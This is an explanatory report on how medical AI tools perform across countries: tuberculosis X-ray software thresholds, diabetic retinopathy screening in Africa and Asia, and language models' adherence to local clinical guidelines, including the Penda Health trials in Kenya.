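In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) compared 12 products on 774 X-rays from a South African survey, 258 of them from people with tuberculosis. Hall (2024) reports in *Comparative Study Evaluates AI Products for Detecting Tuberculosis on Chest X-Rays* that five products had an AUROC above 0.86. INSIGHT CXR and Nexus CXR had the highest specificity at 90% sensitivity.

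Earlier studies had generally found the software about as accurate as local radiologists. *Comparing the accuracy of computer-aided detection (CAD) software and radiologists* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2025) used the same number of X-rays from the survey to compare the 12 products with radiologists from several countries, so the comparison depends less on how one country trains its radiologists.

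In Bangladesh, the newer versions of CAD4TB and qXR did better than local radiologists. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) used 12,890 X-rays from people with symptoms at three centres in Dhaka. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 88.2% and a specificity of 62.8%. At the same sensitivity, both newer versions had a specificity of about 76%. The radiologists knew only each patient's age and sex, so a doctor with the full medical history might have done better.

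### One threshold or seven

An earlier analysis of almost the same patients in the seven countries covered five of the products. The researchers first used a single CAD4TB threshold of about 36 out of 100 in every country, then set a separate threshold for each country to bring sensitivity to 90%.

| Country | Sensitivity with one threshold | Specificity with its own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 80% | 47.6% |
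| Philippines, Uganda, India | Below 90% | 64.4–68.3% |
| Vietnam, South Africa, Madagascar | Above 90%, up to 95.5% | 76.7–80.9% |

The higher specificity in the last group does not mean the software worked better with the new thresholds. In South Africa, it already met the target with the single threshold, with a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 71.6%. Among 1,000 patients there, again with 228 cases, switching to the country's own threshold would avoid at least 39 needless tests but miss eight more cases. A program with enough sputum tests would have little reason to switch.

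In Tanzania, the new threshold would find 23 more cases per 1,000 patients, assuming the same share had tuberculosis. It would also lead to 150 to 280 more tests of people without the disease. WHO's 2021 guide to setting thresholds assumes a sputum test costs $13, which would put the cost of finding each extra case at roughly $100 to $170. That may well be worth paying, despite the poor specificity. Switching to qXR could reduce needless tests, because its specificity in Tanzania was 64% at the same sensitivity.

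Tanzania's low sensitivity of 80% could be partly due to chance, since its confidence interval included 90%. The study included 897 people with tuberculosis, an average of 128 per country. The researchers also chose and tested each country's threshold on the same patients, which tends to make results look better than they would be in new patients.

Several differences besides nationality could explain the results. Only a quarter of the Tanzanian patients with a positive genetic test had a medium or high amount of bacteria in their sputum, compared with three-quarters in Madagascar, and milder disease is harder to see on an X-ray. Uganda used film for part of the study, and staff had to scan it before the software could read it.

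A product's home country did not reliably predict where it would work best. DrAid comes from Vietnam, but with a single threshold it had lower specificity there than in the study as a whole, and higher specificity in India.

### People with HIV or past tuberculosis

The researchers also tried separate thresholds for groups of patients. These are the CAD4TB results after they set sensitivity to 90% in each group.

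| Group | Specificity |
|---|---|
| Men | 73.0% |
| Women | 63.8% |
| People who had had tuberculosis before | 58.2% |
| People with HIV | 46% |

No product reached 70% specificity in the last two groups. Among people with HIV, qXR had the highest specificity, at 53%. Worodria and colleagues found the same problem in people aged 50 and over.

In people with HIV, tuberculosis often involves fewer bacteria and produces fewer of the cavities that make it obvious on an X-ray. The software therefore gives many of these patients low scores. A threshold low enough to find them also flags many people who have HIV but not tuberculosis.

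Past tuberculosis causes the opposite problem, because it leaves scars that can look like active disease and give people who have recovered high scores. Raising the threshold would correctly rule out more of them but miss people whose tuberculosis has returned. In both groups, the scores of people with and without the disease overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. The software would have to rank these patients better or use information that is not in the image.

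Radiologists have similar trouble with scars. In Dhaka, their specificity was 37.6% for people with past tuberculosis and 67.2% for everyone else. The evidence on HIV is less consistent. Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, found that the software's AUROC in South Africa and Lesotho was about the same for people with and without HIV, but much lower for people with past tuberculosis (0.76) than for those without (0.89).

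A clinic could send both groups for a sputum test whatever their score. In the seven-country study, that would have meant testing up to a third of the patients without using the software to select them.

### Thresholds by age and sex in Uganda

Screening people who have not sought care is harder than triage because few of them have tuberculosis and many cases are mild. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) covers 52,835 people aged 15 and over who were screened around Kampala. Staff set up tents near clinics, markets and transport hubs, took X-rays with a portable machine and scored them with qXR. They asked for sputum from everyone who scored at least 0.1, and 382 of the 7,219 people with a valid result tested positive.

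At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, estimated sensitivity was 79.1% and specificity was 94.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9% and reduced specificity to 83.6%. But in Dhaka, qXR reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 0.60. Patients who go to a clinic with symptoms tend to have more advanced disease, so fewer of them have low scores.

About 8 in 1,000 of the Ugandans had tuberculosis. For every 1,000 people screened, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would find about one more case and require testing about 110 more people without the disease. At $13 a test, finding each extra case would cost more than $1,500, about ten times as much as in the Tanzanian example.

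The 83% of people who scored below 0.1 gave no sputum, so Sung and colleagues estimated sensitivity by assuming that 0.1% of them would have tested positive. If the true share were 0.3%, sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 would be 74.5% instead of 89.9%.

Specificity also depends on which people a study includes. Earlier studies of qXR included only people with a sputum result, which left out most of those with clear X-rays and no symptoms. They found a specificity of at most 62% at 90% sensitivity. Scott (2025) also found that software missed the target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity in community screening, although using it could still save money while finding fewer cases.

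Sung and colleagues then looked for the score, for each age and sex group, at which 1% or 2% of people would test positive. They compared these thresholds with a single threshold that gave the same specificity.

| | 1% positive | 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.44 | 0.89 |
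| Single threshold | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Sensitivity, group thresholds | 85.1% | 76.9% |
| Sensitivity, single threshold | 83.5% | 75.0% |

The thresholds are higher for women because fewer of them had tuberculosis, and higher for older people because they have more lung damage from other causes. The gain in sensitivity was small, about one more case found for every 6,500 people screened, and barely statistically significant at the higher thresholds (p = 0.046). Even a gain this small could be worthwhile because the group thresholds require almost no extra testing, but a study in another population would first need to confirm it.

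Sung and colleagues wanted to find as many cases as possible with a limited number of tests, so they raised the threshold for older women. The researchers in the seven-country study wanted to find the same share of cases in every group. The single CAD4TB threshold missed a larger share of cases in women than in men, so they lowered it for women. A program choosing between these approaches has to decide whether finding more cases overall justifies missing a larger share of those in older women, and better data would not settle that question.

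### When the software changes

A new version of the software can need a very different threshold. The table shows the CAD4TB scores that gave 90% sensitivity.

| Patients | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Dhaka | 62 | 50 |
| South Africa and Lesotho | 52 | 21 |
| Seven countries | Not tested | 36 |

At 90% sensitivity, version 7 had higher specificity than version 6 in both places where they were compared: 72.8% instead of 61.4% in Dhaka, and 65% instead of about 55% in South Africa and Lesotho. But a screening program that kept its old threshold after the update could still have missed more cases. In the southern African data, version 6 flagged about half of the people tested at a threshold of 52. With version 7, three-quarters of all those tested scored 34 or less, so the same threshold would have flagged fewer than a quarter.

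A software update can also send more people for sputum tests than the laboratory can handle. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* found that a new version of INSIGHT CXR gave higher scores than the old one. *Beyond overall accuracy* reported that specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1% when the old threshold was kept. For every 1,000 people without tuberculosis, that would mean 769 needless sputum tests instead of 542.

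In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) called for users to be cautious and for regulation. *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends that programs block automatic updates, run the new version alongside the old one before switching, and keep a way to go back.

Nzimande and colleagues found that CAD4TB also needed different thresholds for different X-ray machines, although each machine had imaged few patients with tuberculosis. In their study, version 7 ranked patients better in South Africa than in Lesotho. All the South African patients had their X-rays on one brand of machine that was not used in Lesotho, so the difference may be due to the machine rather than the country.

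### A threshold set in the field in Manila

In Tondo, a poor and crowded district of Manila, the medical aid organization Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) set a threshold without a full accuracy study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff screened 14,739 people from a truck with an X-ray machine and found 633 cases.

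MSF chose its threshold using 641 X-rays taken before it had the software. Radiologists had referred 224 of the people X-rayed, or 35%, for a sputum test. Staff scored the same images with CAD4TB version 7. The 224th highest score was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have led to the same number of referrals. MSF set it at 25 to be cautious.

The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from this group, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5%, and MSF raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, staff found that 1.5% of people scoring 28 to 31 tested positive for tuberculosis, compared with 3.5% of those scoring 32 to 35, so MSF raised the threshold to 32.

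| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 |
| 60 (manufacturer's) | 639 | 252 |

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed seven cases, or one for every 57 tests saved. The manufacturer's threshold would have missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%). The 15.5% that Carnimeo and colleagues give in their discussion counts only the additional cases missed when the threshold rises from 50 to 60.

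MSF's method is cheap and accounts for laboratory capacity. But matching the radiologists' referral rate does not show that the software picks the right people, and the table leaves out everyone who scored below 28. Staff tested people with low scores only if they had symptoms, so nobody knows how many people with tuberculosis but no symptoms the program missed. MSF also bought two more testing machines during the project, which let it keep the threshold lower than it otherwise could have.

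### How a program sets its own threshold

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* describes a more rigorous method. The program recruits people like those it plans to screen, then gives everyone an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever their CAD score. Staff enter the results into an online tool that calculates the sensitivity, specificity, missed cases and testing costs at each possible threshold. The program then chooses the threshold that best fits its aims and budget.

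The size of the study depends on how many people with tuberculosis it needs. To estimate a sensitivity $Se$ to within five percentage points, the number is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times Se\,(1-Se)}{0.05^2}$$

For a sensitivity of 90%, $n$ is 138. If tuberculosis is rare, the program has to test thousands of people to find 138 who have it. The costs below cover only the sputum tests, at $13 each.

| Share with tuberculosis | People to test | Cost of tests |
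|---|---|---|
| 20% | 690 | $8,970 |
| 2% | 6,900 | $89,700 |
| 0.5% | 27,600 | $358,800 |

A separate threshold for people with HIV would require another 138 cases among them. WHO also advises separate studies for settings within a country that differ greatly, such as a city hospital and a rural screening program.

A program that cannot afford this can use stored X-rays from people whose sputum results it already knows, and needs only 138 people with tuberculosis and 138 without. The X-rays must come from people similar to those the program will screen. Hospital patients often have advanced disease, so a threshold based on their X-rays could be too high for community screening, as the manufacturer's threshold was in Manila.

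A tuberculosis program without suitable X-rays can start with a threshold from a similar place that used the same version of the software, then adjust it as MSF did. It should start with the lowest threshold its laboratory can handle, because staff can later see which scores yield few cases. If the threshold starts too high, they will have no sputum results from the people they missed.

*Beyond overall accuracy* suggests also testing a random sample of people below the threshold. This would check the assumption behind the Ugandan results, but it takes many tests. If 0.1% of low scorers have tuberculosis, 1,000 tests would cost $13,000 and find about one case. If 0.3% have it, the same number of tests would find about three, and chance could easily produce that difference. A small program would learn more by pooling its results with those of other programs that use the same software on similar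 people.

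## Diabetic eye screening software in clinics abroad

Software that grades photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, has often stayed accurate when health services used it in a new country. Dark photographs, slow internet connections and missed hospital appointments have caused more trouble than inaccurate grading.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, caused by years of high blood glucose. It usually has no early symptoms, so health services try to photograph the eyes of everyone with diabetes regularly. Laser treatment and injections greatly reduce the chance of blindness, but someone first has to read the photographs. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, or one for every 22,500 patients.

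### From a photograph to a referral

A nurse or technician photographs each eye through the pupil. The software first checks whether the picture is clear enough to grade. A neural network, trained on photographs that people have graded, then looks for signs such as bleeding and leaking vessels. It grades the eye on a five-step international scale: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. In proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed into the eye.

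An eye is usually referable if it has moderate retinopathy or worse, or macular oedema, which is swelling at the centre of the retina. Many programs also refer people with ungradable photographs. Some studies report results for sight-threatening disease, which leaves out moderate retinopathy, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for referable disease.

### A Singaporean system in Zambia and Tanzania

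Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence using deep learning to screen for referable and vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy*, tested software trained on 76,370 images from Singapore's national screening program. They ran it on photographs of 3,093 eyes from 1,574 Zambians with diabetes, whom a mobile unit had screened in 2012. Retinal specialists, whose grading was the reference standard, found 697 referable eyes, including those with ungradable images.

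The software had a sensitivity of 92.25%, a specificity of 89.04% and an AUROC of 0.973. It missed about 54 of the referable eyes, but only one of the 171 with severe or proliferative retinopathy. It flagged about 263 of the 2,396 healthy or mildly affected eyes as referable. These results show that the software could grade Zambian photographs, but not how it would work in a Zambian clinic.

Nova Hub's *Population-Based Eye Screening Study Published in The Lancet* identifies the system as SELENA+. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports that researchers have since tested it and three other commercial products on photographs of 689 people in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. Graders from England's screening program set the reference standard and found referable disease in 379 people.

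| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Medios AI | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% |

In Tanzania, SELENA+ was about as sensitive as in Zambia, but its specificity was 16 points lower. Part of that gap may arise because the Zambian study counted eyes and the Tanzanian study counted people. A healthy person gets a false alarm if the software flags either eye. If errors in the two eyes were independent, a specificity of 89% per eye would become 79% per person (0.89 × 0.89). Errors often affect both eyes, so the effect of counting people is probably smaller than that, and some of the gap may be a real loss of accuracy.

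Three of the products found all 93 people with proliferative retinopathy, and SELENA+ missed one. The researchers had started with 26 systems, but several developers declined to take part or did not reply, and the untested products may be worse.

### Google's system in Thailand

Google developed its system, ARDA, with more than 130,000 images from an American dataset and three Indian hospitals. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports a test of ARDA on 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national program, all of them gradable. The software detected 97% of referable retinopathy with a specificity of 96%, while local graders detected 74% with a specificity of 98%.

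Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, then used the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software graded each patient's photographs during the visit, regional retina specialists checked them afterwards, and other specialists determined the reference grade. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% (95% confidence interval 87.1% to 95.0%) and a specificity of 95.4%. The regional specialists had a lower sensitivity, 84.8%, and almost the same specificity.

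*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares results for Google's system from several countries. For the American and French images, its table gives results at the more sensitive of two settings.

| Test | Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | Referable | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| France, 2016 | Referable | 96.1% | 93.9% |
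| India, 2019 | Moderate or worse | 88.9–93.0% | 92.2–97.8% |
| Thailand, 2022 | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, 2025 | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The system lost little accuracy in Asia. The results from India are weaker evidence of transfer than those from Thailand, because the training data included Indian images.

### When the software rejects the photograph

During the Thai trial, Google researchers also watched nurses use the system and interviewed them. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a conflict between the image quality the software required and what 11 busy clinics could produce. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that more than a fifth of the images failed the software's quality check.

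Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. The pupil narrows in a bright room, so less light reaches the retina and the photograph comes out dark. Eye drops widen the pupil, but they take time to work and blur the patient's sight for hours. Some cameras also work better than others with small pupils. Cataracts, which cloud the lens, can spoil a photograph in any light.

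The software ran on remote servers, so nurses had to upload every image. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours. Under the old system, a specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks, but patients did not have to wait for it at the clinic.

Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work, and nurses thought some of the trips unnecessary. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the team changed the rules during the study so that an eye specialist reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral.

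How a study counts rejected images can change its results more than moving the software to another country does. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people screened, 100 have referable disease. The software rejects the photographs of 20% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it, and has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity among the rest.

| How the study counts the 200 rejected people | Sensitivity | Specificity | People referred |
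|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 95% | 95% | 112 |
| Counts them as referred | 96% | 76% | 312 |
| Counts them as not referred | 76% | 96% | 112 |

The second row shows what happens if the hospital sees every patient whose photograph was rejected. The third is closer to what happens if those patients never go to the hospital. Many published figures resemble the first row. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies from low- and middle-income countries left ungradable images out of their results.

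Developers can also make the quality check stricter, which tends to improve accuracy on the remaining images. In the Indian sample that Brant and colleagues studied, Google's software rejected 20.9% of photographs, while human graders could not grade 13.1%. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60.

The software rejected 947 of the 4,537 Indian photographs and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674. Under the program's rules, more people could therefore be sent to hospital because of poor images than because of retinopathy. The actual number sent because of poor images would be lower, because staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and use drops if all of them failed.

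### Recent results from India

By 2025 Google's system had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. To check its accuracy, Brant and colleagues had American ophthalmologists grade a random sample of its photographs from 45 sites. The system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four severe or proliferative cases as only moderate, which was still enough for a referral.

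The sample included only images on which all three graders agreed, and these are probably easier for software too. The published percentages imply that the software rejected the photographs of about a dozen of the 146 people with severe or proliferative disease. The program referred them as ungradable, so it could save their sight only if they went to hospital.

Other products did much worse in public clinics in northern India. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three products on 250 patients. Sensitivity for any retinopathy ranged from about 60% to 98%, and specificity from 14% to 96%. One product flagged 446 of 500 eyes, but the reference grader found retinopathy in 133. The researchers excluded a fourth product, approved by American regulators, because its specificity was too low.

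The researchers chose the product with the best overall results, had the company train it further, and used it on 343 patients at a health centre in Punjab. It detected 78.9% of referable eyes but only 26.5% of those with macular oedema. The paper gives a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for any retinopathy, but these figures appear to be swapped. The software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189, so the sensitivity cannot have been 99.6%. If it was 64.7%, the extra training did not improve detection.

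This software rejected too few poor images, the opposite of the problem with Google's. It rejected only four of the 50 eyes that human graders could not judge, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts. A clinic that saw few rejections might wrongly think its photographs were good.

Poor lighting and power problems initially made 26% of the images ungradable. Staff sealed the screening room's windows and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes to widen their pupils. With these and other changes, 95.6% of images were gradable.

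### Getting patients to the hospital

Of the 64 people referred from the Punjab health centre, only nine were known to have gone for a further examination, and five of those went to places without eye care. Researchers reached 28 of the 64 by telephone, so others may have gone. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

*Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 of 159 older people (14.5%) in Punjab attended after a referral. This evidence is only partly separate, because some of the screening took place at the same health centre in the same months. The COVID-19 pandemic had also closed some clinics.

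Faster results can lead more patients to see a specialist. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes a randomized trial of 2,378 people at 24 Tanzanian hospitals. Half received a result from software and face-to-face counselling at the screening visit. The others waited for a health worker at a hospital to read their photographs and telephone them. Among those with referable disease, 35.9% of the first group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the second. Those who went took an average of 10.9 days in the first group and 36.9 days in the second.

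The trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the counselling, and a human grader who gave results immediately might have done as well. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* combined six studies and found that attendance was 1.89 times as high with software (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The effect varied widely between studies and was largest where programs had also changed whom they referred.

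Even in the Tanzanian group with better attendance, nearly two-thirds of the people who needed a specialist did not see one in time. If software flags 92 of 100 people with referable disease and 35.9% of those flagged attend, 33 reach a specialist. Flagging all 100 would raise that number to 36, while keeping the original software and raising attendance to 50% would raise it to 46.

Rich countries also have trouble fitting the software into their clinics. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) reports that a pilot for Pacific peoples ran into problems with computer systems, changes to care and clinicians' readiness.

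### Why photographs may transfer better than blood tests

Retinal software checks images for the damage that defines diabetic eye disease, and a retinal haemorrhage looks much the same in Lusaka as in Singapore. Blood-test models rely on less direct evidence. For example, the British COVID-19 model that did little better than chance in Vietnam used measurements that many other infections also change.

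The way researchers test the software also favours it. Everyone in these studies has diabetes, so the case mix varies less than it does between an emergency department and an intensive care unit. The reference standard is usually a human grade of the same photograph, and the software was trained to imitate such grades. If the photograph does not show the disease, both the grader and the software can miss it. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that photographs are a poor way to detect macular oedema compared with optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section.

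Comparing the software with these scans in several countries would be a harder test. If its accuracy varied widely between those countries, the comparison with human graders would have missed a failure to transfer. The case for photographs would also be weaker if the British COVID-19 model stayed accurate in ordinary emergency patients in Vietnam.

Researchers could also run one product on similar patients in several countries, with the same cameras and graders, and count every rejected image. A large loss of accuracy would be strong evidence against the idea that retinal photographs transfer well. Results from London already suggest that this idea does not hold for every product. Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) reports that eight systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people without visible retinopathy.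 Depending on the product, that rate differed between groups of patients by 0.5 to 44 percentage points. A health service therefore needs to test the product it plans to buy, even if other retinal software has worked well nearby.

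## Language models and local clinical standards

Retinal software does one job, and a clinic can look up its referral rule. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can comment on a blood count, a body mass index and a kidney test in one answer, but it has no list of thresholds that a hospital can inspect. Even if the doctor or patient does not name a country, the answer will follow some country's standard.

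Clinical guidelines can differ between countries even when they rely on the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. American guidelines combine bone density with a risk score of about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries use bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables. The same patient could qualify for treatment under one set of guidelines but not the other.

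### How a model arrives at a standard

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including medical articles, guidelines and websites. If most passages about neutropenia put the limit at 1,500, the model will tend to produce that number. It picks up drug choices and assumptions about disease prevalence in the same way.

A case that names no country still contains clues, such as its language, spelling, units and drug brands. In simplified form, with $c$ standing for each possible country, the probability of an answer is

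$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{case})=\sum_{c}P(c\mid\text{case})\times P(\text{answer}\mid\text{case},c)$$

Suppose the details of a case suggest an 80% chance that it comes from a country where overweight starts at a BMI of 25, and a 20% chance that it comes from one where overweight starts at 23. For a patient with a BMI of 24, the answer "healthy weight" then has a probability of 80%. Models usually give one of the most likely answers instead of listing them all, so the lower threshold may rarely appear.

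Naming the country in the prompt makes the model more likely to apply that country's standards, but this helps only if the training text included its guidelines, preferably the latest edition. A clinic can also put the guideline into the prompt or have the model search for it. Further training on local material changes the model's defaults for every later question, but it costs more and someone has to repeat it when the guidelines change.

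### American defaults and outdated guidelines

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that language models default to American standards. The study tested seven models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on pairs of cases written by the researchers, with one case taking place in the United States and the other elsewhere. Without a guideline in the prompt, every model followed the relevant guideline more often in the American cases, by an average of 11.1 percentage points.

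*PsychEthicsBench* (2026), a test based on Australian mental health ethics, also found a bias towards the United States by searching answers for phrases such as "American Medical Association" and "in the United States". These phrases are weaker evidence of bad advice, because an answer can cite an American organization and still be right in Australia.

The language of a prompt can also change the advice. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash gave different recommendations for the same symptoms when they were described in different languages. When the prompt stated that the patient was in the United States, the model applied norms suited to that location. The paper recommends naming the country in the instructions, or having the model ask where the patient is before it gives advice. The study tested only one model. No doctors or native speakers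 independently checked the wording, so differences in translation may explain part of the result. The study also did not compare the model's advice with local doctors' answers, so it cannot show which advice was right.

Language models also repeat standards from outdated text. In 2023 researchers found that models sometimes repeated obsolete race-based formulas, such as the race factor in kidney function estimates. Developers have since replaced those models, but newer ones still often follow old guidelines. When asked about recently revised recommendations in a separate part of the 2026 test, the seven models followed the new version 70.9% of the time on average. Letting them search the web raised that figure by 4.6 percentage points, and putting the revised guideline in the prompt raised it by 15.0.

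When the researchers supplied the old edition instead, every model did worse than it had with no guideline. A clinic can therefore change which standard a model applies fairly easily, but it has to supply the right one. A hospital in Chennai that gave the model an American guideline might get worse advice than if it had given it none.

### Questions from African clinics

*AfriMed-QA* (2024) contains 15,000 questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. The 30 models tested did clearly worse on its multiple-choice questions than on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Performance also varied by country and specialty. The African questions may have been harder or less carefully edited, so the gap does not prove that the models lacked local knowledge.

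General models did better than those with extra biomedical training. Training on more medical text does not necessarily make a model better suited to Africa, especially if most of that text comes from elsewhere. Small models that can run on a clinic's own devices would be useful where internet connections are unreliable, but they struggled to reach a passing score.

Models did much better in a later Kenyan study. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma in July and August 2025 on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Kenyan family physicians rated the models' and clinicians' answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had produced them. The models averaged 4.25 to 4.72 for following medical guidelines, while the Kenyan clinicians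 averaged 2.86. The gap was smaller in ratings of how well the answers took account of local culture and resources, where the best model scored 4.86 and the clinicians 4.33.

The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the clinicians wrote their answers by hand and more than half had less than a year's experience. The prompt also told each model that it was a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and should use local guidelines. The study therefore shows that models can give good Kenyan advice when the prompt names the country, but not what they would recommend if it didn't.

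### The decision aid at Penda Health

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues tested a tool there called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). When a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, the tool sends the record to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red rating with advice. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning but can ignore its advice.

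Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and in total 57 had it and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions for March and April, after Penda had begun coaching clinicians to use the tool.

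| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

The doctors still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, and only 29 of the 108 doctors were from Kenya, so some may have judged Kenyan care by the standards of their own countries. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and OpenAI paid for it.

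Penda adapted the model to Kenya with written instructions, without further training. The instructions describe the clinics and summarize some of the national guidelines. For urinary infections, they recommend nitrofurantoin or a cephalosporin and advise against cotrimoxazole as a first choice. They explain that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, although its name sounds like a cephalosporin antibiotic. They also tell the model to consider local diseases "without over-indexing on tropical diseases". After clinicians complained, Penda revised the instructions so that the tool no longer called for tests the clinics could not run.

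Some clinicians still wanted a closer match to local standards. One asked for Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attack and hypertensive emergency. Adding guidelines for every disease would make the instructions very long, so a tool for one kind of patient may be easier to adapt. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for newborn care that the team tried at two public facilities in Kenya.

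### Whether patients did better

The 2025 study found no significant difference in how patients felt about a week later. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of the tool at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

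After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The unadjusted odds were higher with the tool, possibly because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. If patients at such clinics were more likely to return or get worse, the unadjusted figures would make the tool look less effective than it was.

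The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect. Most patients recovered whichever clinician they saw. Two weeks is also too short to show the benefit of finding diabetes or kidney disease early, and a wrong threshold for these diseases may cause harm over years.

The trial did confirm that the tool improved clinicians' notes and decisions. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. So the improvement in the earlier study probably wasn't just a result of using foreign raters. But the reviewers in both studies worked from written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so the higher ratings may partly reflect better documentation.

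NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes the tool as safe. Reviewers linked none of the trial's six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to the tool, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare serious harm. Neither study compared GPT-4o with and without the Kenyan instructions, so they cannot show how much the local adaptation contributed.

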